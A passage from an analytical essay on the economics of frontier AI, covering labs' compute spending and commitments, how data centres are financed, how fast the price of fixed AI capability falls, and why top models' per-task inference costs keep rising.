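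Outsiders can't check whether each model earns back its own cost, because the companies report revenue for the whole business. Even if every model earns back its cost, the company can lose money every year. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model costs $1 billion and earns $2 billion the following year, after the cost of serving it. That year the company also pays $4 billion for the next model, so it is $2 billion short. A year later it earns $8 billion, pays $16 billion and is $8 billion short. The gap quadruples each year, and somebody has to finance it until growth slows.

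Spending on development has also grown more slowly than total computing spending, at least at OpenAI, where the total more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. The company spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and about half of its computing went to research and development. Development therefore took roughly $8 billion, about 1.6 times the $5 billion spent on it in 2024.

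Anthropic divides its computing spending differently. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Together these exceed Anthropic's quarterly totals, which were about $5.6 billion for the second quarter and, according to Epoch AI, around $3 billion for the first. The $9.7 billion may therefore be the total for all computing. Either way, at least three-quarters of the spending went on something other than serving paying customers.

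### What the companies have signed up to buy

Anthropic disclosed its spending commitments in the filings for its public share sale. The filing of 2 November 2026 gave a total of $895.4 billion, and an amendment eight days later raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for computing, and the payments extend over nineteen years.

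| Period | Anthropic's commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

Only some of Anthropic's spending commitments are firm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the 2 November filing as putting $213.8 billion in arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on a condition, such as the supplier finding finance, a site or regulatory approval. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due in the first twelve months. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver.

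These sums fall well short of fourfold growth. Four times the present rate would be about $160 billion in the coming year, and Anthropic has committed to $71 billion, less than double what it spends now. It can buy more at short notice, as it did in the third quarter, so the commitments are a minimum. Dario Amodei has explained the caution by saying that a company must order capacity years before it knows its revenue. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it can't pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. Anthropic's own customers have committed to far less. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and many of its contracts let customers cut their use with little or no notice.

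OpenAI's plans point the same way. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a presentation from July 2026 that puts spending on computing and infrastructure at $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. In February the company had given investors a target of about $600 billion, though that figure may have covered less. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and grows at a steady rate, the $856 billion total implies growth of about 65% a year. Tripling every year would bring the five-year total to

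50 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) = $6,050 billion

or seven times what OpenAI told its prospective partners it would spend.

OpenAI's disclosed contracts support a lower figure still. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that they amount to $614 billion by 2030, with a peak of $184 billion in 2031, assuming every project goes ahead on time, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Even the slower plan needs outside money. The July presentation projects that OpenAI will pay out $278 billion more than it takes in by the end of 2030, while its yearly revenue rises from about $36 billion to $350 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the 2026 shortfall roughly 80% above an earlier forecast.

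### The ceiling on the labs' share

Epoch AI's argument for a slowdown starts from the computing power that the leading developers do not yet use. If chips take three months to install after their sale, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them and Anthropic 1.2 million, or 18% together. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI brings the total to 6.1 million, or 38%. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the five developers used about half. Smaller developers, image generators and the systems that choose posts and advertisements use much of the rest.

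So the labs can grow faster than the industry for a while, by renting a larger part of what it builds. The industry's own growth is easy to estimate. Large cloud companies increase their capital spending (capex, the money that goes on buildings and equipment) by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI reckons that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year:

1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times as much new computing each year

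Using the faster improvement rate since 2023, 1.49 times a year, gives 2.5. That matches Epoch AI's count of chips sold since 2024. The stock of installed chips grew faster in 2025, when it about tripled.

A lab that quadruples its computing every year must then take a growing share:

share after t years = share now × (4 ÷ yearly growth of the world's stock)ᵗ

In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's stock of AI chips, and that stock triples each year. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. If the stock instead grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do, their share reaches 40% in a year and a half and 80% in about three years, around the end of 2028. Other users would presumably bid up prices well before then, and Google and Meta have no reason to give up the chips that run their own products.

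Once the share stops rising, fourfold growth requires the whole industry to grow fourfold, so capex would have to rise 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7 times, every year. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. At that growth rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI itself dramatically accelerates economic growth.

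The argument applies only to growth in computing, and AI could keep improving after that growth slows. Constant capital spending would still add chips every year, and newer chips are better. Individual training runs could also grow by taking a larger share of the computing a company already has. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research and development computing in 2024. Raising that share to 40% would allow a run four times as large without increasing the budget, but would cut the company's other research computing by a third.

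Power sets a similar limit. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If it reaches 12, capacity will have grown 2.5 times a year, down from three times a year in the previous two years. A Stanford course page gives much lower growth rates for supply, 45% a year for chip production and 15% for energy capacity, and treats the lowest as the limit for everyone. OpenAI's growth shows that this is too strict. A fast-growing user can take electricity from other uses, just as a lab can take chips from other developers, but that source of growth runs out too. Some construction is already late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

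### Who pays for the data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so other companies have to pay most of the upfront cost. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Until recently, they could pay for their chips from the cash their existing businesses generate. But that cash has grown by about 23% a year since 2023, while their capital spending has grown by 70% a year. Epoch AI extended both trends and expected capital spending to exceed the cash in the third quarter of 2026.

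It did so on schedule, at least for the four companies whose results appear in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) and Fitzgerald. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capex.

| Company | Quarter in which Epoch AI's trend turns negative | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Planned capex for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | First of 2027 | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
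| Meta | Third of 2027 | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Third of 2028 | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |

The four companies' combined free cash flow was negative $26 billion in one quarter. Alphabet's and Meta's turned negative earlier than the trend implied. A $5.2 billion European fine accounts for part of Alphabet's shortfall, and a build-up of unsold chips for some of the rest. The four companies' capex in that quarter was over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow for the six largest spenders in both 2026 and 2027.

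A cloud company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a chip at once and earns money from it for years. The five that Epoch AI tracks were all profitable, but negative free cash flow means that they now depend on lenders. They issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute, based on nearly $50 billion that investors lent for Anthropic's expansion. Of this, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy over a gigawatt's worth of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold, and Broadcom, which supplies them,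 makes up most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion went to five data centres, where Google backs the rent. Lenders arranged much of this financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so they were betting on future growth.

The interest rates show how much the backing matters. Most of the lenders with Broadcom's protection accepted 5.75%. Those without it, who are also repaid last, wanted 8.5% and supplied $4.5 billion. Epoch AI takes this smaller loan as a sign that investors will bear Anthropic's risk directly, though they had lent little on those terms. The organisers hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion, about fifteen times what these deals raised. Google, one of the two companies whose credit made the loans attractive, is now spending more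 cash than it takes in.

Suppliers also put in money directly. Amazon contributed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Both companies sell computing to OpenAI. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays some of its chip rent with $42 billion of notes arranged with Broadcom at 9% interest. The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, and at that rate a debt grows by about half in five years.

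People who run smaller cloud companies are more pessimistic. The Information introduced a discussion with executives of CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda by calling capital, not computing, the main bottleneck. All three companies depend on borrowing to buy chips, so a credit shortage would affect them first, but it could also affect the labs. Anthropic's November filing added a warning that some of its suppliers depend on outside finance and may deliver late, deliver less or charge more if they can't get it. Credit therefore looks available to a lab backed by a rich supplier, but much less certain for the rest of the capacity the labs are counting on.

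### The same ability for less

Developers need less computing each year to train a good model, which makes all of this matter less, but the popular measures of that decline are easy to misread. One is the "densing law", a finding published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and summarised in *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, which says that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model would need only about an eleventh as many parameters to do as well a year later.

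A small model that outperforms an older, larger one is not necessarily cheaper to train. Training cost depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, and developers make small models good partly by training them on far more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B scores higher on standard tests and is much cheaper to run, with one twenty-second of the parameters, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which took more than twice the FLOP.

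Chinese developers' accounts are better evidence, because they are in dollars. The best-known figure is DeepSeek's $5.576 million for the final training run of V3. Denain and Wu's figures imply that MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs in roughly a year, and Z.ai about $27 million. Each of these sums is less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4.5 alone. The resulting models are not far behind, either. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on tests of cybersecurity skill.

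These figures leave out staff and all computing other than the final runs. If DeepSeek divided its computing between final runs and everything else as MiniMax and Z.ai did, V3's run would correspond to $25–45 million of research and development computing. The figures also omit the leaders' spending on experiments that a follower can skip. Nor have the cheaper models brought in comparable money. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, Epoch AI estimates, which gives the leaders a reason to keep paying for their few months' advantage. (Differences in prices and markets explain some of that gap too.)

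The leading developers' budgets tripled or quadrupled every year even as training methods became more efficient. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. When each dollar of computing buys more ability, and customers pay for ability, it makes sense for developers to spend more.

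Developers have not put all the savings into larger runs. GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, and Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models at or below 10²⁶ FLOP while its spending on computing grew about fourfold that year. In both cases the extra money went mainly to other things, including experiments and serving customers. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, had a record run. Better methods can therefore hold down the price of a particular run for a year or two without reducing the developer's budget.

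If AI systems took over the research, spending on chips might no longer be the main thing that sets the pace of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves the methods for training AI, faster and faster, on existing hardware. Forethought thinks the best objection is that limited computing power would hold this process back, and the leading developers' budgets give that objection some force. Better methods come from experiments, which need chips, and the AI systems doing the research would need chips too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026.

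## The case that AI use is getting cheaper as fast as forecast

The best-known forecasters predicted that the fixed-capability price of AI, the least that anyone has to pay for a given level of performance, would fall about tenfold a year. They have been fairly accurate, since that price has fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year since 2024. They didn't promise that the newest model would get cheaper or that bills would shrink. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected lower prices to lead to "much more use".

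### What the forecasters said

Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, made the tenfold claim for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. For each month, he looked up the cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25. In November 2021 only GPT-3 reached 42, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B reached it at $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. The price of a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4 in March 2023, had fallen 62-fold in about 20 months, or 12-fold a year.

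These figures cover only past prices. Appenzeller called future prices very hard to predict and thought the fall in prices might slow, because some of its causes might run out. He also noted that OpenAI's best model at the time, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that the cost of using "a given level of AI" falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example doesn't fit that rate. He said the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but in Epoch AI's price table it fell fivefold, from $37.50 per million tokens to $7.50. Altman probably meant the smaller GPT-4o mini, which cost 1/144 as much as GPT-4. Whether GPT-4o mini offered the same level of AI is debatable, because it beat GPT-4 when human judges compared chatbots' answers but fell short of GPT-4's 86%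 on the MMLU benchmark. By February 2025, the cheapest model in the table to reach 86% was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.18 per million tokens, a fall from GPT-4's price of about 17-fold a year.

Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 Altman was saying OpenAI was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter". The phrase doesn't include a price, so nobody can check the claim.

The price table comes from a 2025 study in which Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching many levels of performance on six benchmarks. For each level, it listed the models that set a new lowest price and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, with a median of 50-fold. Epoch AI made no forecast, and it warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

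The 900-fold rate is based on four models released within seven months. In May 2024 GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at $7.50 per million tokens. In December Microsoft's small Phi 4 got the same score at $0.12. Extending the fitted line to a full year turns this 62-fold fall into the 900-fold rate. Without Phi 4, the rate is about 30-fold. The slowest rate, ninefold, is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on short programming problems and is based on six models over 18 months.

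Prices fall much more slowly when ability isn't held fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which means they fall by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year, respectively. Economy models also improve every year, so their users get much of the progress as better answers rather than lower prices.

### Where the savings come from

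The cost of an answer is roughly a product of three things:

cost of an answer ≈ active parameters × cost per parameter for each token × tokens processed

In an early analysis on LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT sorted the known methods according to which of the first two they reduce. Reasoning models have made the third just as important.

Developers reduce the number of active parameters by training small models better. In distillation, a large model writes out solutions with its reasoning, and the developer trains a small model to imitate them. Developers also train small models on far more text than they once thought worthwhile, because they pay the extra training cost once and save money on every use. Appenzeller mentions a 1-billion-parameter model that outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the smaller model takes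 1/175 of the arithmetic to process each token. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 make a similar saving while staying large, if the provider has enough customers using them at once.

Lower-precision arithmetic reduces the cost of running a model. Servers used to store each parameter in 16 bits, and Appenzeller expected 4 bits to become common on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for a gain of at least fourfold. At 4 bits, Llama 3 8B would shrink from 16 gigabytes to 4. An H100 could read it in 1.2 milliseconds instead of 5, and would have another 12 gigabytes free for users' conversations. Lower precision makes the model somewhat less accurate, and further gains are limited because 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

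Speculative decoding exploits the fact that a chip writing an answer spends most of its time fetching weights. A small, cheap model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes hardly longer than producing one token. The server keeps the draft up to the first token that the large model rejects, and the large model supplies the next one itself. If it accepts each drafted token with probability p, and the draft has k tokens, one pass yields on average

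1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ tokens

With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each one, the model produces an average of 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. The checking rule can be set up so that the quality of the text doesn't suffer. The gain shrinks on a busy server, where large batches already keep the arithmetic units occupied and every rejected token is wasted work.

DeepSeek trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, so it can draft tokens without a separate draft model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) lists this as one of three techniques behind the model's efficiency, along with its mixture-of-experts design and its compressed cache.

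Compressing the key-value cache lets more users share a chip. An H100 running Llama 3 8B has room for only three conversations of 128,000 tokens, but storing each cached value in 8 bits instead of 16 would make room for seven. Other methods reserve memory only as a conversation needs it, or have the model attend to only some of the earlier tokens.

Software engineering also lowers the cost of running models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, under human direction, rewrote the kernels that run it (the small programs that carry out a chip's basic operations), which helped cut the cost of serving it by 20%. The model also designed and ran experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Newer chips add another 1.3- to 1.5-fold improvement a year.

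The number of tokens can fall too, although reasoning models at first raised it steeply. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

Because the savings multiply, a large fall in cost doesn't require a dramatic advance in any one of them. Suppose that in one year chips improve 1.4-fold, active parameters halve, answers become a third shorter and better software saves a sixth. The cost of an answer then falls by a factor of

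1.4 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 ≈ 5

(These are invented figures, and real savings overlap. Speculative decoding and large batches both use the same idle arithmetic, for instance.)

### Separating better methods from chips and competition

Prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the fall comes from better methods. They compared the cost of running a whole benchmark, because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes many tokens.

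Scores and token counts came from Epoch AI. Prices came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks what they cost, in copies of its website that the Internet Archive saved from April 2024 to October 2025. For each model they took the cheapest provider's prices and multiplied them by the tokens used. They did this for three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the American mathematics competition AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs. For each one they fitted

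log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

where logit(score) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). This transformation makes an improvement from 90 to 95% count for more than one from 50 to 55%. The coefficient c is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at a fixed score. In the main analysis they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a customer who compares prices wouldn't choose it.

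The table gives the factor by which the cost fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without the effect of better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

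For all models, each of the three intervals includes the forecast tenfold fall. The interval for SWE-bench Verified, which is based on only 13 data points, also includes the possibility of no fall. The evidence is therefore weakest for the benchmark where it would be most useful, because SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three to the work people now give coding agents.

Gundlach and colleagues used the open-weight column to account for competition. Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so rival hosts should push its price down close to the cost of running it. If the price keeps falling after that, the fall should reflect lower costs. They then divided the annual rate of decline by 1.43 to remove the effect of better chips, which leaves about threefold a year for better methods. Using Epoch AI's figure for chips since 2023, 1.49, would hardly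 change the result.

On the mock AIME, the 11.7-fold fall in price is the product of three factors: about 3.3 for methods, 1.4 for chips and 2.5 for whatever distinguishes closed models from open ones, which may include profit margins shrinking under competition. On GPQA Diamond, that last factor is only about 1.2. Competition could therefore explain much of the fall or very little, and the uncertainty intervals are too wide to tell which.

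The hosts of open models may also have cut their margins. Erdil found that in 2024 companies hosting Llama 3 charged less than twice what the chips cost to rent. Even if hosts went from charging double their costs to charging exactly their costs over the 18 months of data, that would explain a fall of only 1.6-fold a year, and better methods would still explain about twofold a year.

An earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues on LessWrong shows how much the estimated fall in prices depends on the method. They used prices nearly all from May 2025, regardless of a model's age, so that every host had access to the same chips. For open models, they estimated a fall of about 12-fold a year by tracking the cheapest model in each band of scores, but only three- to fourfold using a regression across models. Both figures are per token, so neither accounts for models that write longer answers.

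Costs fall fastest for the abilities that appeared most recently. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI had found the same pattern. Timing may explain part of it, because the first model to reach a new score tends to be expensive and have no rivals.

Customers have to change models to get these savings. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a developer changing the price of an existing closed model. When they included all models in the regressions, even those that were poor value, the estimated fall in price was slower. For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the fall was only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval around that estimate includes a price rise.

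### Fewer tokens for the same score

In February 2026 Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It was replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that the best models stay expensive because they use more computation per task. In April 2025 o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December GPT-5.2, at low effort, needed about 5 million.

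That is 8.6 times fewer tokens. The cost fell only about threefold, because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is

3^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 5.2 times a year

The same score cost a third as much, even though the list price per token rose. Anyone tracking the list price would have concluded that AI was getting more expensive. The cost fell because the newer model needed far less written reasoning. Distillation and cheaper chips could explain the saving only if they reduced the number of tokens, since the price per token did not fall.

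Two models from one company on one benchmark don't establish a trend, and Epoch AI described its overall estimate, that costs fall five- to tenfold a year, as very rough. The difference between those rates soon becomes large. Epoch AI imagines a software task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. After two years, the task would cost $500 if costs fell tenfold a year and $2,000 if they fell fivefold.

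### The cheap models of 2026

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80% in July 2026. By OpenAI's own comparison, Luna performed about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, which would be a 17-fold fall in a year.

Some of the price cut may not reflect lower costs. If the two software gains OpenAI reported for Sol were separate and applied equally to Luna, they would cut Luna's cost by about 30%. Older improvements or a smaller margin may explain the rest. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI replaced Luna and Sol with GPT-6 versions at half the price or less, and again credited better inference and caching.

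A week later OpenAI also replaced GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says the new model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, the flagship released earlier that month, at a fifth of the price. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Astra. Outside tests support this. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts the new model one point behind Astra on a combined index of many tests and two points behind on an index of coding agents. On the combined index, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task and Astra cost $3.26, about 4.5 times as much.

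The 4.5-fold difference in under a month overstates the fall in cost, because GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't quite reach Astra's score. GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairer comparison. It was on sale in July, scored five points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol and cost $1.99 per task. By the end of September, a customer could get a higher score than GPT-5.6 Sol's for $0.72 per task, a 2.8-fold fall.

Anthropic's smallest models have followed a similar course. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (Anthropic, October 2025) reports that the model coded about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, released five months earlier, at a third of the cost. At that rate, the price would fall 14-fold in a year. Haiku 4.5's successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, came out in October 2026. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reports a price cut of exactly the forecast size for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

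*Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) shows why customers save less than the cut in list price suggests. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50. Beyond 100,000 tokens, however, the new price is five times as high, which is half the price of Haiku 4.5. The new model also splits text into smaller pieces, and a long prompt Willison tested came to about 1.25 times as many tokens. At that ratio, the cost of processing the same text fell about 8-fold for short prompts and 1.6-fold for long ones. *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* (Gangwar, 2026) puts the saving at nearly 75%. A customer who had spent a quarter of their Haiku 4.5 bill on long prompts would save about that much.

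Willison considered the old Haiku expensive even when it came out, and GPT-6 Luna had reached the new price two weeks earlier. The market price of Haiku 4.5's level of ability has therefore probably fallen less than Anthropic's own price. Users can limit the new model's reasoning but can't switch it off. When Willison had it draw a pelican on a bicycle, the picture cost 0.09 cents at the lowest effort setting and 3.4 cents at the highest, 36 times as much at the same price per token.

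### Whether cheap models are really as good

All of these estimates depend on the assumption that two models with the same score are equally useful. Epoch AI doubts this for distilled models, which do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem to be more brittle elsewhere. Its own price data contain examples. Phi 4, the model behind the 900-fold rate, equals GPT-4o on science questions but scores lower on MMLU. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B cost $0.07 per million tokens in October 2024, less than 1/500 of GPT-4's launch price. Human judges preferred its answers to GPT-4's, but it scored 75% on MMLU against GPT-4's 86%. Small models have less room to store facts, which may be why they can match larger models on science puzzles and casual conversation but not on general knowledge.

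The measured rate of decline can therefore depend heavily on the benchmark. Other researchers, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the expected cost of getting a correct answer, including failed attempts, fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another. A buyer learns little from either figure without trying the cheap model on their own task.

Contamination is a separate problem. A model may have seen the test questions in training, or its developer may have tuned it to the test. Either would raise its score without making it more useful. Appenzeller and Epoch AI both acknowledged this, and Epoch AI thought tuning to benchmarks had become more common since 2024. By 2026 it considered its own earlier price study unusually vulnerable to the problem.

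Contamination distorts the trend only if it gets worse over time, because inflating every model's score equally would leave the measured rate about the same. If contamination increased from 2024, as Epoch AI suspects, it would make newer, cheaper models look better than they are in the period when prices seemed to fall fastest. That is a good reason to prefer the estimates of five- to tenfold over the median of 50. The later estimates also count the tokens that reasoning models use, while the earlier study left those models out.

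Epoch AI also expects that models below some number of parameters can't be good general agents, however well developers distil them. If so, the price of each ability would fall quickly until the smallest adequate model had learned it, and after that only as fast as chips and software improved. The price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU fits this pattern. In Epoch AI's table, it fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.20 in December 2023, about 17-fold a year, and then to $0.07 by October 2024, or 3.5-fold a year. The 1.7-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond is not much faster than better chips alone would produce.

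A floor of this kind wouldn't stop newer abilities from becoming cheap, and the 2026 models show that it hasn't yet. It would matter most to people with simple needs. On Epoch AI's weighting of three input tokens to one output token, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each cost $0.20 per million tokens, nearly three times as much as Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did two years earlier. The two newer models are far more capable, but a user whose task the older model already did well would pay more per token for ability the task doesn't need.

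## The case that the best models stay expensive because they compute more per task

The price of a given level of ability falls every year, but many customers want the best model on sale, and the best models do far more computing per task than their predecessors. Gundlach and colleagues found that as the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Toby Ord argues that progress will increasingly depend on spending more per task. The best results do cost more per task each year, which supports his argument, but this doesn't show that agents are getting more expensive compared with the people who could do the same work.

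### How more computing improves an answer

A model does a nearly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so the simplest way to make it compute more is to let it write more tokens. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and goes back when something looks wrong, and the user pays for all the tokens this takes.

Agents add tool calls. The agent runs a program or opens a file, reads the result and decides what to do next, and at each step the model needs the whole history so far. Suppose each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens. The history ends up at 200,000 tokens, but over the whole task the model takes in

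2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 99) ≈ 9.9 million tokens

of earlier history. The cache makes most of these cheap, though not free, and twice as many steps means about four times as much history to take in.

A user can also buy repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance. This helps only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt, such as a test that a program passes or fails. The programming system AlphaCode solved almost nothing on its first try and over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries, but needed a million to solve over 30%, according to a survey of ways to score AI agents by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests them. Where no automatic check exists, a user can take the most common answer, but this stops helping after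 several hundred attempts.

Several agents can also work in parallel, on separate parts of a job or on different solutions to the same problem. This saves time, but the user pays for every agent.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI argues that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code.

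Better models can also make use of more computing. In cybersecurity tests, larger budgets used to increase the cost, mostly without raising the success rate. Since November 2025, AISI has found that the newest models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allow.

### A cost that recurs with every use

A developer has to recover both the cost of training and the cost of each answer:

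cost per task = training cost ÷ number of tasks + inference cost per task

With invented figures, a $500 million training run adds 50 cents to the cost of each task if it is spread over a billion tasks, but only 5 cents if it is spread over ten billion. Having more customers doesn't reduce the cost of computing each answer, except for what the provider saves through fuller batches. If an answer costs 10 cents to compute and a new method uses 30 times as many tokens, every answer costs $3.

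Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that reinforcement learning (RL) added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, while their headline scores took around 30 times as much inference. RL improved the answers somewhat even at the same length, but most of the gain came from longer reasoning, which the models could use well only after RL.

Cheaper tokens may not make up for the extra computation per task. In the invented example below, the price per token falls to a fifth, but each attempt uses 20 times as many tokens, so an attempt costs 20 ÷ 5 = 4 times as much.

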